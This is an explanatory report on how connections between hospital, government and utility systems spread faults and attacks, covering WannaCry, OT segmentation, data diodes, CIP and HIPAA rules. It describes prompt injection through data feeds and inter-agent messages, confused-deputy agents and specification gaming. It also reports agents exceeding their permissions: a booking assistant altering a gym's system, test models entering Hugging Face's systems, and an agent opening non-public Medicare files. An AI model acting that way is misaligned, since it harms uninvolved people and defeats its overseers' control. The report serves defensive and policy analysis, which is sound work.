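Unlike a software fault, which spreads along whatever connections happen to carry it, an attacker searches for connections and can try again on one that resisted an earlier attempt. Security is therefore one of the main reasons governments and operators give for keeping systems apart. In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies published advice on AI-driven threats. The first measure on their list, as Cyber Daily reported it, was to remove unnecessary access paths, limit outside connections and isolate systems that do not need to be exposed. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* advises replacing or isolating old systems where possible.

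In the branching model of a cascade, a failure has a fixed chance of crossing each connection. An attacker can raise that chance by trying repeatedly. If a connection's defences have a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, they have a 35% chance of stopping ten in a row (0.9¹⁰). In practice, a defence that has stopped one method will usually stop it again, but the attacker can switch to another method or another connection.

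### Moving from one system to the next

Intruders often break into one system and then move through others to reach the one they want, which is called lateral movement. Suppose criminals want the patient records of the hospital in the hypothetical city. The hospital has good defences, but its security also depends partly on a small company its staff have never heard of, which maintains the utility's forecasting tool and lacks good defences. The criminals break into the company's systems, use its maintenance account to enter the utility's network, and from there attack the connection that carries the list of power cuts to the hospital.

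Software often accepts a request because of the system that sent it, without checking who is behind it. This inherited trust makes it easier for an intruder to move from one system to the next. If a utility's software grants every exemption from power cuts that a hospital's tool requests, anyone who takes over the tool can decide which district keeps its power.

An attacker may not need to take over a system. A confused deputy is a trusted system that someone misuses to do what they are not allowed to do themselves. Suppose a temporary clerk in the welfare department is not allowed to see the register of people on home oxygen, but the department's AI agent is. The clerk asks the agent which addresses to call first if the power fails, and the agent replies with names and streets from the register. The software never checks whether the clerk has permission to read it. The log records only that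 an authorised agent read a file it often reads.

### WannaCry in the NHS

Connections can help an attacker even without any AI, as the WannaCry attack of 12 May 2017 shows. WannaCry was ransomware, which locks computers until the owner pays. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, and the NHS was not a specific target. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it reached NHS organisations over the internet, including through N3, the broadband network linking all NHS sites in England.

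The WannaCry attack affected at least 80 of the 236 English trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other NHS services. Digital Health's *NHS could have fended off Wannacry disruption says NAO report* (2017) gives the first published count, which was 81. The attack also infected 603 other NHS organisations, including 595 GP practices. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at over 19,000. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

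WannaCry locked devices at 34 of the 80 trusts it disrupted. The other 46 were not counted as infected, although some had a few infected devices. Central advice came too late, so these trusts took steps such as shutting down email and other systems on their own initiative and going back to pen and paper. Shutting down email also cut them off from the national bodies trying to coordinate the response, so staff shared information through WhatsApp on their own phones. The health department had a plan for such an attack but had never tested it locally. Disconnecting during the attack may well have been sensible, but it did a lot of harm because few people had practised working without the connections.

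The harm also reached organisations outside the infected trusts. The National Audit Office found that nobody knew how many NHS organisations had lost access to records because they shared data or systems with an infected trust. Some trusts could not communicate with social services, which may have delayed the discharge of patients who needed care at home.

The case for fewer connections within the NHS is less clear. Every infected organisation had Windows computers that were unpatched or too old for Microsoft to support. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT, said that properly managed firewalls would have protected even those computers. But NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, so a trust could not count on its neighbours to be secure. The Five Eyes agencies now warn that AI is shortening the time between the disclosure of a weakness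 and its first use in an attack, which leaves organisations less time to fix it.

### Instructions that arrive as data

Engineers usually consider a read-only feed one of the safer connections. The hospital receives the utility's list of power cuts, and the utility cannot change anything in the hospital. An attacker could distort the bed forecast by putting false numbers in the list, but could not make the forecasting tool do anything except forecast.

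A language model weakens this protection because it receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and can mistake one for the other. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in the model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. Suppose the hospital replaces its forecasting tool with an agent, and the utility's list has a column for remarks. Anyone who can write a remark can now try to influence how the agent uses its tools, which might include access to patient records. The feed is still read-only, and the utility still has no access to the hospital's systems. Any harm would come from the hospital's own agent, using permissions the hospital gave it. The agent would then be a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its permissions.

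If an attacker has compromised the welfare department's agent, its messages can carry hidden instructions to the utility's agent, which may treat them as a legitimate request and pass them on. Accidental errors can spread the same way, but an attacker words the instructions so that the next agent will accept them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also list emails, web searches and replies from software tools as routes for such instructions. They recommend filters, but describe input controls as only a partial remedy.

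AI bought to defend systems can also let attackers in. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns security chiefs that badly designed or governed AI can open new routes for attack if it has too much access, relies on untrusted inputs or acts automatically without adequate safeguards.

### The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026

The agencies' joint guidance on agents sorts the risks into five categories and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

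Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs. In one scenario, an organisation lets an agent manage purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access, which allows the attacker to change contracts and approve payments. The organisation is slow to notice because the logs show a trusted agent carrying out every step and so look normal.

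Design and configuration risks come from an insecure set-up. For example, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only when it starts, then keeps relying on them. If an attacker compromises a scheduling component from another company, poor segmentation lets the attacker move from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Behaviour risks are that an agent acts unexpectedly or that someone persuades it to cause harm. For example, an insider might ask an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the IT group. Without any insider involved, an agent told to keep a server running might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means achieving a goal as written in a way that defeats its purpose.

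Structural risks arise from the connections among agents, tools and the outside world. In one scenario, tightly coupled agents plan, look up information and carry out tasks. A small coordination flaw makes them replan and hand each other vague subtasks until the computers are overloaded. Some parts fail, agents invent the missing results, and other agents accept them. Then one agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool. The tool sends harmful instructions back into the system, compromises a second agent and exposes sensitive data.

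The last category, accountability risks, concerns what happens after an error. For example, several agents together approve a payment or update a record incorrectly, and investigators cannot tell from the scattered logs which one caused the error.

The structural scenario is the most useful for an operator considering connections, because it begins as an accident and could end as an attack. If one team in a hospital handles malfunctions and another handles intruders, each could assume the early signs are the other team's problem. But many things would have to go wrong in sequence, and the agencies do not estimate how likely that is.

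Their main advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. Until standards and testing methods mature, operators should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put containment and the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency. In the hypothetical city, this would rule out using an agent to decide which districts lose power or to handle the home-oxygen register.

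The guidance also states that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". It gives no figures and names no operators, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the agencies' advice. Operators may be going further than the agencies think wise, or the agents may be doing minor jobs in these sectors. Reid and colleagues found that organisations seldom coordinate agents deliberately, which fits either explanation.

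### Agents that nobody connected

An agent with web access can reach another organisation's system even if nobody has set up a connection, because any public website is already open to it. The organisation that runs the website may not know that an agent has visited, and its list of approved connections would not include the agent.

In August 2026 an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), responding to a report by ABC News, called the incident an example of the unintended behaviour its guidance had described. The harm was small, but it fell on someone who had nothing to do with the assistant, and a hospital patient could lose a place on a waiting list in the same way.

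A much more serious incident had become known the month before. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards deliberately turned off. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the models left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, to look for the test's solution. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in the test had exchanged messages.

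The case closest to a hospital or a government department concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the typical safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), it then opened both public and non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia.

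OpenAI reported that the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The target was not an AI system, so the case provides little evidence about how two connected AI systems would affect each other. The missing safeguards also make it weak evidence about the agents that companies sell.

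It is better evidence of how long an uninvited agent can go unnoticed. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past tests, but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had spent the time validating and investigating the facts. OpenAI's email went to an address for tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a hearing in October that the agency might not have discovered the breach without the email. He also warned that others could deliberately use agents in the same way.

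Separation probably helped limit the damage. The portal was an old, standalone system for aggregate data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and ministers said Medicare's main system was not compromised. However, it is not known whether the agent would have gone further if it could have. The government planned to move the portal's data to a better-protected site and ordered departments to urgently review the security of their outdated systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported.

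The number of sites known to be involved grew. Ministers initially described the agent's contact with three other government websites as normal. At the October hearing, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, including the Medicare portal, and that some of the data was not public. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had done things nobody intended. Later that month, the Australian Signals Directorate's annual threat report, quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, listed the unintended actions of AI agents among new threats.

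Australia's parliamentary committee on AI sent early advice to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted an immediate review of the protections on government data, and independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents.

Government agencies carried out a separate rapid review. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations, accepted them all and announced plans for an AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One recommendation is to consider an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*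 (2026) quotes another, which is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time.

Albanese had said in September that investigators would also examine why government systems failed to detect the agent. The government released the review's recommendations without its findings, so any answer the review reached is not public.

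## How utilities separate their control systems

The Medicare portal that OpenAI's agent entered was separate from Medicare's main system, which probably limited the damage. Utilities separate their systems more systematically, because an intruder could open a circuit breaker or stop a pump. They call the computers that monitor and control physical equipment operational technology (OT), unlike the information technology (IT) that handles email, billing and other office work. Engineers divide these networks into parts and restrict what passes between them, which is called segmentation.

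### The levels of a utility's network

Engineers usually describe such a network with the Purdue model, which researchers at Purdue University developed in the early 1990s to organise computers in factories. They did not design it for security, but it works well for that purpose because each level mostly needs to communicate only with its neighbours. In December 2025 CISA and ASD’s ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, published guidance on AI in OT with seven partner agencies. They used the model to sort current and possible uses of AI:

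| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and devices that move valves or switches | None of its own, but its readings help to train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that run one process automatically | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or keep a process in a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | The screens and software staff use to oversee one process | Models that detect early signs of faulty equipment and alert an operator |
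| 3: site-wide supervision | Records and oversight for a whole site | Models that predict maintenance needs or recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Language models and agents that improve business processes, and tools that search OT and IT data for intruders |

Utilities typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where the language models may work on data exported from the control system. This is common practice rather than a rule, but there are good reasons for it. A small predictive model takes in a fixed set of numbers and can run inside a controller with no outside connection. Many language models run in a supplier's data centre, so using one at level 2 could mean connecting the control room to the internet. It would also give attackers a way to try to manipulate the model through the text it reads.

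### From a substation to a dispatcher

In the hypothetical city, a substation supplies the hospital's district at 33,000 volts. At 16:00 the instruments at level 0 measure a current of 800 amps, and a controller at level 1 works out the load:

load = √3 × 33,000 volts × 800 amps × 0.95 ≈ 43.4 MW

The 0.95 is the power factor, which accounts for current that does no useful work. The controller sends the result to the control room, where the dispatcher sees it on a screen at level 2. A database called a historian stores it at level 3.

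The utility's forecasting tool runs on the business network, partly because it needs weather forecasts from outside. The historian sends a copy of the reading to a buffer network between levels 3 and 4, and the tool reads the copy there. If the tool fetched the reading directly from the historian, anyone who took over the tool would have a path into the control system. Firewalls on both sides of the buffer block any connection straight through it, so an intruder on the business network would have to break into a machine in the buffer and then get past another firewall to reach the control system.

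The utility can restrict the outgoing link further with a data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction. A common design is an optical fibre with a light source at the control system's end and only a detector at the other. An attacker might get past a firewall by changing its settings or exploiting a flaw in its software, but no software change can send data back through the diode, because the detector cannot emit light.

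The drawback is that the receiving side cannot confirm that anything arrived, so the sender may transmit each reading several times. If one copy in 1,000 is lost and the losses are independent, all three copies of a reading will be lost only once in a billion readings. But if the receiving server is off for an hour, every copy sent during that hour is lost, and the historian cannot detect the loss.

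At 16:05 the tool predicts that the district will need 51 MW at 18:00, 1 MW more than the transformer can carry. The forecast cannot travel back through the diode, so it appears on a separate screen in the control room. The dispatcher compares it with the live readings, decides to move some of the load to another substation and types the command into the control system herself.

With this arrangement, an attacker who takes over the forecasting tool cannot open a breaker but can still show the dispatcher a false forecast. Mistakes in the weather data can also make the forecast wrong. The loop between the hospital's tool and the utility's could also continue through the dispatcher's decisions. Her main protection is that the live readings reach her by a route the forecasting tool cannot alter.

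A diode also keeps out software updates, so someone has to carry them in on a memory stick or a laptop, which is a well-known way in for attackers. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably travelled on a memory stick to computers with no internet connection. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) recommends encrypting the data on such media, auditing how staff use them and verifying digital signatures.

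### Zones, conduits and perimeters

The Purdue levels are little help in separating two machines on the same level, but IEC 62443, an international family of standards for industrial security, covers this case. An operator groups equipment with similar security needs into a zone and treats every channel between zones as a conduit, which needs its own protection. For example, the devices that disconnect an overheating transformer could form one zone, and the ordinary controllers beside them another. An intruder who took over the controllers would still have to cross a conduit to disable those devices.

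The standards also grade the threats a zone should withstand, from accidental harm to attacks by well-funded groups with specialist skills. The operator chooses the grade after assessing the risk, so two utilities can both follow IEC 62443 and still separate their systems to very different degrees.

North American utilities must also follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. For the more important control systems, a utility must set up an electronic security perimeter around the network. Traffic may cross it only at identified points, where the utility must block anything it has no reason to let through. People who connect from outside must go through an intermediate computer and prove their identity in more than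 one way.

*FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) quotes a NERC definition that covers access across the perimeter only through a "bi-directional" connection. A true one-way link therefore appears to fall outside the definition, which gives utilities a legal as well as a technical reason to install data diodes.

The rules for less important systems are lighter, but regulators have been tightening them. In 2023 FERC approved requirements on suppliers' remote access to these systems, as Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) explains. FERC (2026) has since approved a standard that requires utilities to authenticate remote users. FERC reasoned that someone could coordinate an attack through many small systems, even though none of them matters much to the grid alone.

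A perimeter was easier to draw when each control system had its own machines. Many utilities now want to run several virtual computers on one physical machine. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approves 11 revised CIP standards that allow this, which take effect on April 1, 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Under the revised standards, the perimeter can be a boundary in software, with points that control what may cross it. The requirements for vetting and training staff will also extend to the people who administer the shared machines, according to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026).

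If one of those machines fails, everything running on it can fail with it. Ransomware groups already attack the software that manages virtual computers, according to Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of the industrial security company's annual review. When they encrypt that software, operators can no longer see or control equipment that still works.

### What the agencies ask of AI in control systems

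The load reading reaches the forecasting tool by a route that closely follows the December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the control network, so that an AI system has no standing access to that network. Where data has to reach a business network, they recommend one-way transfer through a buffer that the operator audits.

The agencies also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone notices them. The limit has to allow some control of this kind, because the agencies' list of uses includes models in level 1 controllers, which may act too quickly for a person to approve each step. For AI that changes control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human involvement.

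A person in the loop can help only if the alarms are worth reading. One of the guidance's fictional examples is a tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Suppose a company has 1,000 generators, of which 10 will fail in the next 30 days, and the tool catches 90% of failures but also raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy machines:

true alarms: 0.9 × 10 = 9

false alarms: 0.05 × 990 ≈ 50

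Only about 15% of the alarms are real, although the tool sounds accurate. The agencies therefore tell operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often it will be right. They also list human error as one possible effect of too many alarms.

Operators should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they switch. For example, a utility might return to its old forecasting method whenever the AI forecast is off by more than 5% for three hours in a row. But staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to work without it, so the fallback may fail if nobody practises it.

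The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. By safety they mean preventing physical harm to people and property. They reason that AI can fabricate information and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone. This goes further than the Five Eyes agencies' later advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks, because it also covers language models that aren't agents.

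The same entry in their list of risks mentions a greater danger of cascading failure "due to tighter coupling of actions". They don't explain the phrase or give an example, but it fits Perrow's argument. If one model sets the output of several generators, a single error can affect all of them before anyone can intervene, while separate controllers might make different mistakes or none.

The guidance is voluntary and includes no test results showing how much each measure helps. Most of its advice extends established operational technology practice to AI, which makes it credible, but a utility would have to find out for itself whether its dispatchers can catch a bad forecast.

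### When the intruder is already inside

In April 2026, CISA and four other American departments and agencies published a guide to zero trust in operational technology (OT). Under zero trust, a system doesn't accept a request merely because of where it comes from, and defenders assume an intruder has already got in. A perimeter alone doesn't provide this, since machines inside it often trust each other. According to CISA, most OT networks run without authentication or encryption.

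CISA still calls segmentation one of the most effective controls in OT, and says isolation prevents cascading failures across connected systems. But it warns against buying equipment on the assumption that an air gap (no network connection at all) or segmentation will keep it safe. People can bridge air gaps, and firewall rules can allow too much traffic. If staff use the same account for the office network and the control system, an intruder who steals a password in the office may be able to log in to both. CISA therefore advises against connecting the two login systems.

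Zero trust as usually applied in offices could be dangerous in a control room if it kept an engineer from logging in while a boiler was overheating. CISA therefore calls emergency access non-negotiable. It recommends documented procedures for such cases and possibly short-lived emergency accounts, with close auditing. Old controllers often cannot check who sent a command, so a hardened computer called a jump host, which all remote users pass through, has to do it for them. CISA also considers it generally safer to sign messages than to encrypt them, because an expired certificate will not stop operations if the messages remain readable.

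Each zone should be able to perform its critical functions without outside networks, so that an operator can disconnect it during an attack without shutting it down. In 2017, many NHS trusts could not do this with their email. CISA warns that suddenly isolating a system can cause an accident. It wants operators to decide beforehand who may disconnect what, and to test their response plans at least once a year.

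Security software poses its own problem because many products need a constant connection to their maker. CISA suggests a server in the buffer network that downloads updates and passes them on. The server might also let staff test an update like CrowdStrike's on a few machines before installing it on the rest.

### How far practice matches

In Fortinet's *2026 State of Operational Technology and Cybersecurity Report* (2026), a survey of more than 700 operational technology (OT) professionals, 24% said intrusions in the past year had affected both their IT and their OT, down from 60% a year earlier. Fortinet takes this as a sign that more organisations are separating the two. But Fortinet sells firewalls, and other answers in its survey suggest the opposite. The share with no segmentation or visibility in their OT rose from 1% to 5%, and the share whose intrusions affected only OT rose from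 22% to 30%. The share who rated their security processes at the highest maturity level fell from 49% to 17%, which Fortinet attributes to more realistic self-assessment. Changes this large in one year could also mean that different kinds of organisations answered each time.

The security firm Dragos found poor separation between office networks (IT) and control networks (OT) in 81% of its assessments. These were its own clients, who may have hired it because they suspected a weakness, so the figure doesn't show how common poor separation is among all utilities. Of all the incidents Dragos has responded to, 73% involved stolen credentials for a VPN, which is an encrypted connection for remote users, or a jump host, which is a machine users must go through to reach the control network. A jump host reduces the number of ways in, but it also makes the remaining one more valuable to an attacker.

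*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports a survey of 330 professionals, about a fifth of them in energy, by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. About 22% of respondents had an incident in their control systems in the previous year, and half of those incidents involved unauthorised access from outside. That half represents only about 36 organisations, so the proportion is a rough estimate. No more than 13% had fully introduced more advanced controls on remote access, such as recording sessions or approving each one as it happens. Almost a third had no central list of their remote access points, and without one, an operator cannot be confident about how separate its systems are.

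The most common obstacle, which 60% named, was a lack of time, money or staff. Regulation may help limit the harm from incidents. Sites with mandatory rules had about as many incidents as the others, but about half the rate of financial losses and safety effects. Regulated sites may be larger and richer, which could explain part of the difference.

### Ways around the separation

On 29 December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The attacks did not disrupt energy generation or distribution, according to Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026).

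CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that each wind-farm substation the attackers compromised had a single Fortinet device, reachable from the internet, that served as both firewall and VPN entrance. The attackers got in through these devices, then used default passwords to access operators' screens and controllers. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* relays CISA's advice that operators should require suppliers and installers to change such passwords. Even a utility with a well-designed network can depend on whether a contractor has done this.

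In August 2026 CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that attackers had also hit a second heat and power plant that December. They got in through a private APN, a mobile service that keeps an organisation's devices on their own network, separate from the public internet. Investigators took more than three months to work out what had happened, and said nobody had observed this route before. Their account of the attack begins at a wind farm. A private network blocks outsiders, but it may offer little protection against an intruder who has taken over another site on it.

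CERT Polska and Dragos attribute the December attacks to different groups. The attacks targeted conventional control equipment, so they are better evidence about weak separation than about AI.

Suppliers can also carry an attack past a perimeter without knowing it. In 2014 attackers hid malware called Havex in software that several makers of industrial equipment offered on their websites. Customers downloaded the software from a company they trusted and installed it themselves. A supplier of AI forecasting tools could spread an attack the same way, especially if it retrains its models often and customers install each new version without testing it.

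### Inverters, batteries and virtual power plants

A growing share of the equipment that affects the grid has never been inside a utility's perimeter. Solar panels and home batteries need an inverter, which converts their current into the kind the grid uses. Many manufacturers monitor and update their inverters through a cloud service. Companies also run virtual power plants, which are software that directs thousands of home batteries, solar panels or car chargers as if they were one power station, often using forecasts of demand and prices.

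A home battery belongs at levels 0 and 1 of the Purdue model, but it receives commands from the internet over its owner's broadband, with no buffer network or dispatcher in between. The CIP standards don't cover this connection, because they apply to the bulk power system and exclude local distribution, where homes connect.

A single battery hardly matters, but the total can. Continental Europe holds about 3,000 MW in reserve for sudden losses of power. If a home battery supplies 5 kW, this many would have to stop at once to use up the reserve:

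3,000,000 kW / 5 kW = 600,000 batteries

If the batteries switched from supplying 5 kW to charging at 5 kW, 300,000 would be enough. They would rarely all be running at full power, so the real number would be higher. A faulty update or a bad price forecast could have the same effect as an attack. If several companies' software responds to the same price, their batteries could also start the kind of swings that arise when too many homes react together.

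Operators have lost remote control or had it misused, though on a smaller scale. In February 2022, as Russia began its invasion of Ukraine, an attack on a satellite network cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon. The turbines kept generating automatically, which supports CISA's advice that each zone should be able to run on its own. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that someone in China had remotely disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024. Reuters could not establish how many inverters were disabled.

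Some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask whether a product can work without a connection and to insist on being able to switch the AI features off. This covers part of the problem, because a utility can put these terms in its contracts for substation equipment but has no contract for its customers' home batteries.

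Yet those batteries already affect the utility's forecasts. The 43.4 MW that the substation measured at 16:00 excludes demand met by the district's own solar panels and batteries. If a virtual power plant changes its evening schedule, the load will change too, and the utility's forecasting tool will have no data on the change until the next reading.

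## Why hospitals and government departments keep systems apart

A utility isolates its control system mainly to stop intruders from operating the equipment. Hospitals and government departments worry about intruders too, but they also keep systems apart because of privacy law, safety approvals and fear of liability. In many other cases, nobody chose to separate the systems. For example, a hospital may have two systems, one bought in 2012 and the other in 2021, that cannot read each other's files.

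### Deliberate and incidental reasons

It helps to ask what would have to change before an operator connected two systems.

| Reason | Example | What would end the separation |
|---|---|---|
| Security (deliberate) | A hospital blocks office computers from reaching its infusion pumps | A decision to accept the risk |
| Patient safety (deliberate) | A maker tested its sepsis alarm only for alerting nurses | New tests, and perhaps a new authorisation |
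| Privacy law (deliberate) | A welfare department may not use its home-oxygen register for just any purpose | A legal basis for the new use |
| Liability (deliberate) | Neither a hospital nor a utility wants to answer for a wrong power cut | A contract that settles who pays |
| Separate procurement (incidental) | Two departments chose different suppliers | The next round of purchasing |
| Old software (incidental) | A records system cannot send data automatically | An upgrade |
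| Incompatible formats (incidental) | Two laboratories use different codes for the same blood test | A translation program |
| No budget (incidental) | Everyone wants a link but nobody has paid for it | A grant |

An ordinary purchase can remove a barrier that nobody set up on purpose. A hospital's new records system may come with a ready-made link to the bed-planning software, and someone in the IT department may switch it on without asking how the two systems will behave together.

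Separation that nobody planned can also protect systems less than it seems to. A small hospital may have pharmacy and records systems that cannot exchange prescriptions, so staff have to retype each one. If both systems run on one undivided network, an intruder can still move freely between them. Hospitals often lack the money to fix either problem. Mondaq's *Stay Off The HIPAA Wall Of Shame* lists old systems, staff shortages and tight budgets among the difficulties that small and rural American providers face in improving security.

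The official reasons for keeping systems apart in hospitals and government departments are mostly about intruders, patient safety and privacy, and many of the barriers are older than the AI tools behind them. There is no good evidence that operators keep the barriers because they worry about how AI systems might behave together, though some may have considered this in risk assessments they never published. If protection against joint behaviour is largely a side effect of barriers kept for other reasons, an operator could remove that protection without noticing.

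### Medical devices on a hospital network

A hospital's network carries traffic for infusion pumps, scanners and patient monitors as well as for email and payroll. Engineers try to put the medical devices in separate network segments. An infusion pump, which delivers a drug at a set rate, has to exchange data with the server that holds its dose limits, but it does not need to contact a payroll computer or a website. The firewall around the pumps can therefore allow traffic to and from that one server and block everything else. If someone in payroll opens an infected attachment, the malware has no direct route to the pumps. It might still reach them through the server, so the server needs protection too.

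Medical devices depend on segmentation more than office computers do, because they are harder to update. A scanner can stay in use after Microsoft stops supporting its version of Windows. Even when an update exists, the hospital usually has to wait for the scanner's maker to check that it won't interfere with the images. Ransomware exploited out-of-date Windows computers in the NHS in 2017, and a scanner that can't be updated will have the same weakness for years.

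AI tools can require new openings in these boundaries. If a tool that looks for strokes on brain scans runs in its supplier's data centre, the hospital has to let the scans out and the results back in. A utility can send load readings to a forecasting tool through a one-way link because its dispatcher can read the forecast on a separate screen. The hospital could also use a separate screen, but it would lose much of the benefit if doctors had to look for urgent results outside the patient's record.

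### When a device's output drives another system

Regulators authorise a medical device for an intended use, which covers what it does, which patients it is for and who uses it. In the United States, the maker of a device cleared through the usual process must apply again before making a major change to that use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A new connection can count as such a change even if the device stays the same.

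Suppose a sepsis alarm flags 30 patients a day, of whom 5 have sepsis. Its maker obtained authorisation for it to alert nurses. A nurse needs about four minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the 25 false alarms cost the ward 100 minutes a day, which it may consider worthwhile. The hospital then connects the alarm to its bed-scheduling software, which reserves an intensive care bed for six hours whenever the alarm goes off:

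25 false alarms × 6 hours = 150 bed-hours a day

150 / 24 = 6.25 beds

The alarm is as accurate as before, but its mistakes now take up more than six intensive care beds around the clock. The original tests could not have shown this, because they measured how well the alarm helped nurses. They would also provide little evidence of what happens when the alarm fails to produce a score. A nurse might notice the gap, but the scheduling software might treat a missing score as zero and give the patient's bed to someone else.

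A maker is unlikely to accept responsibility for a use outside its instructions, so a hospital that connects systems in a way the instructions don't cover may have to answer for the link alone. Under European law, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the maker's legal obligations, and that could include a hospital. If a maker intends its device for use with other equipment, European rules also require the whole combination to be safe, including the connection. This requirement is probably the closest hospital regulation comes to covering how connected systems behave together, although legislators wrote it for medical equipment in general, without AI in mind.

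Many hospital AI tools are not medical devices. In 2016 Congress removed administrative software, such as scheduling and billing tools, from the US legal definition of a device. A bed forecast like the one in the hypothetical city would probably count as administrative, so an American hospital could let it influence a utility's power cuts without asking a medical regulator.

### The proposed US rule on segmentation

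In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed requiring organisations that handle patient records to segment their networks. The proposal would amend the Security Rule under HIPAA, a 1996 law on health insurance and medical privacy. The current rule calls some protections "addressable", which means an organisation can decide that one is unreasonable in its circumstances and document why. Becker's Hospital Review's *The hospital cyber crackdown explained* reports that the proposal would abolish this category and make nearly every protection mandatory.

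HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) would require a hospital to use technical controls to separate its relevant systems in a "reasonable and appropriate" way, and to test those controls at least once a year. HHS does not prescribe a design, because the right one depends on the hospital's network and risk analysis. To explain the need for separation, HHS describes an organisation that runs a payment till and its patient records on the same network. An intruder who breaks into the till can move on to the records.

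The proposal would also require a unique identifier for every person, device and program that uses these systems, so that the hospital could trace what each one did. This could make it easier to tell whether a nurse or an AI tool changed a record. But HHS argues for segmentation as a defense against intruders, and a hospital could comply fully and still have two AI tools that disrupt each other through a permitted channel.

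HHS also acknowledges that most devices will eventually become legacy devices, meaning ones that nobody can reasonably protect against current threats, and that replacing them will cost some hospitals money. It would therefore exempt many older devices from a separate requirement to encrypt patient data, as long as the hospital has installed the maker's updates and added other protections, which could include segmentation.

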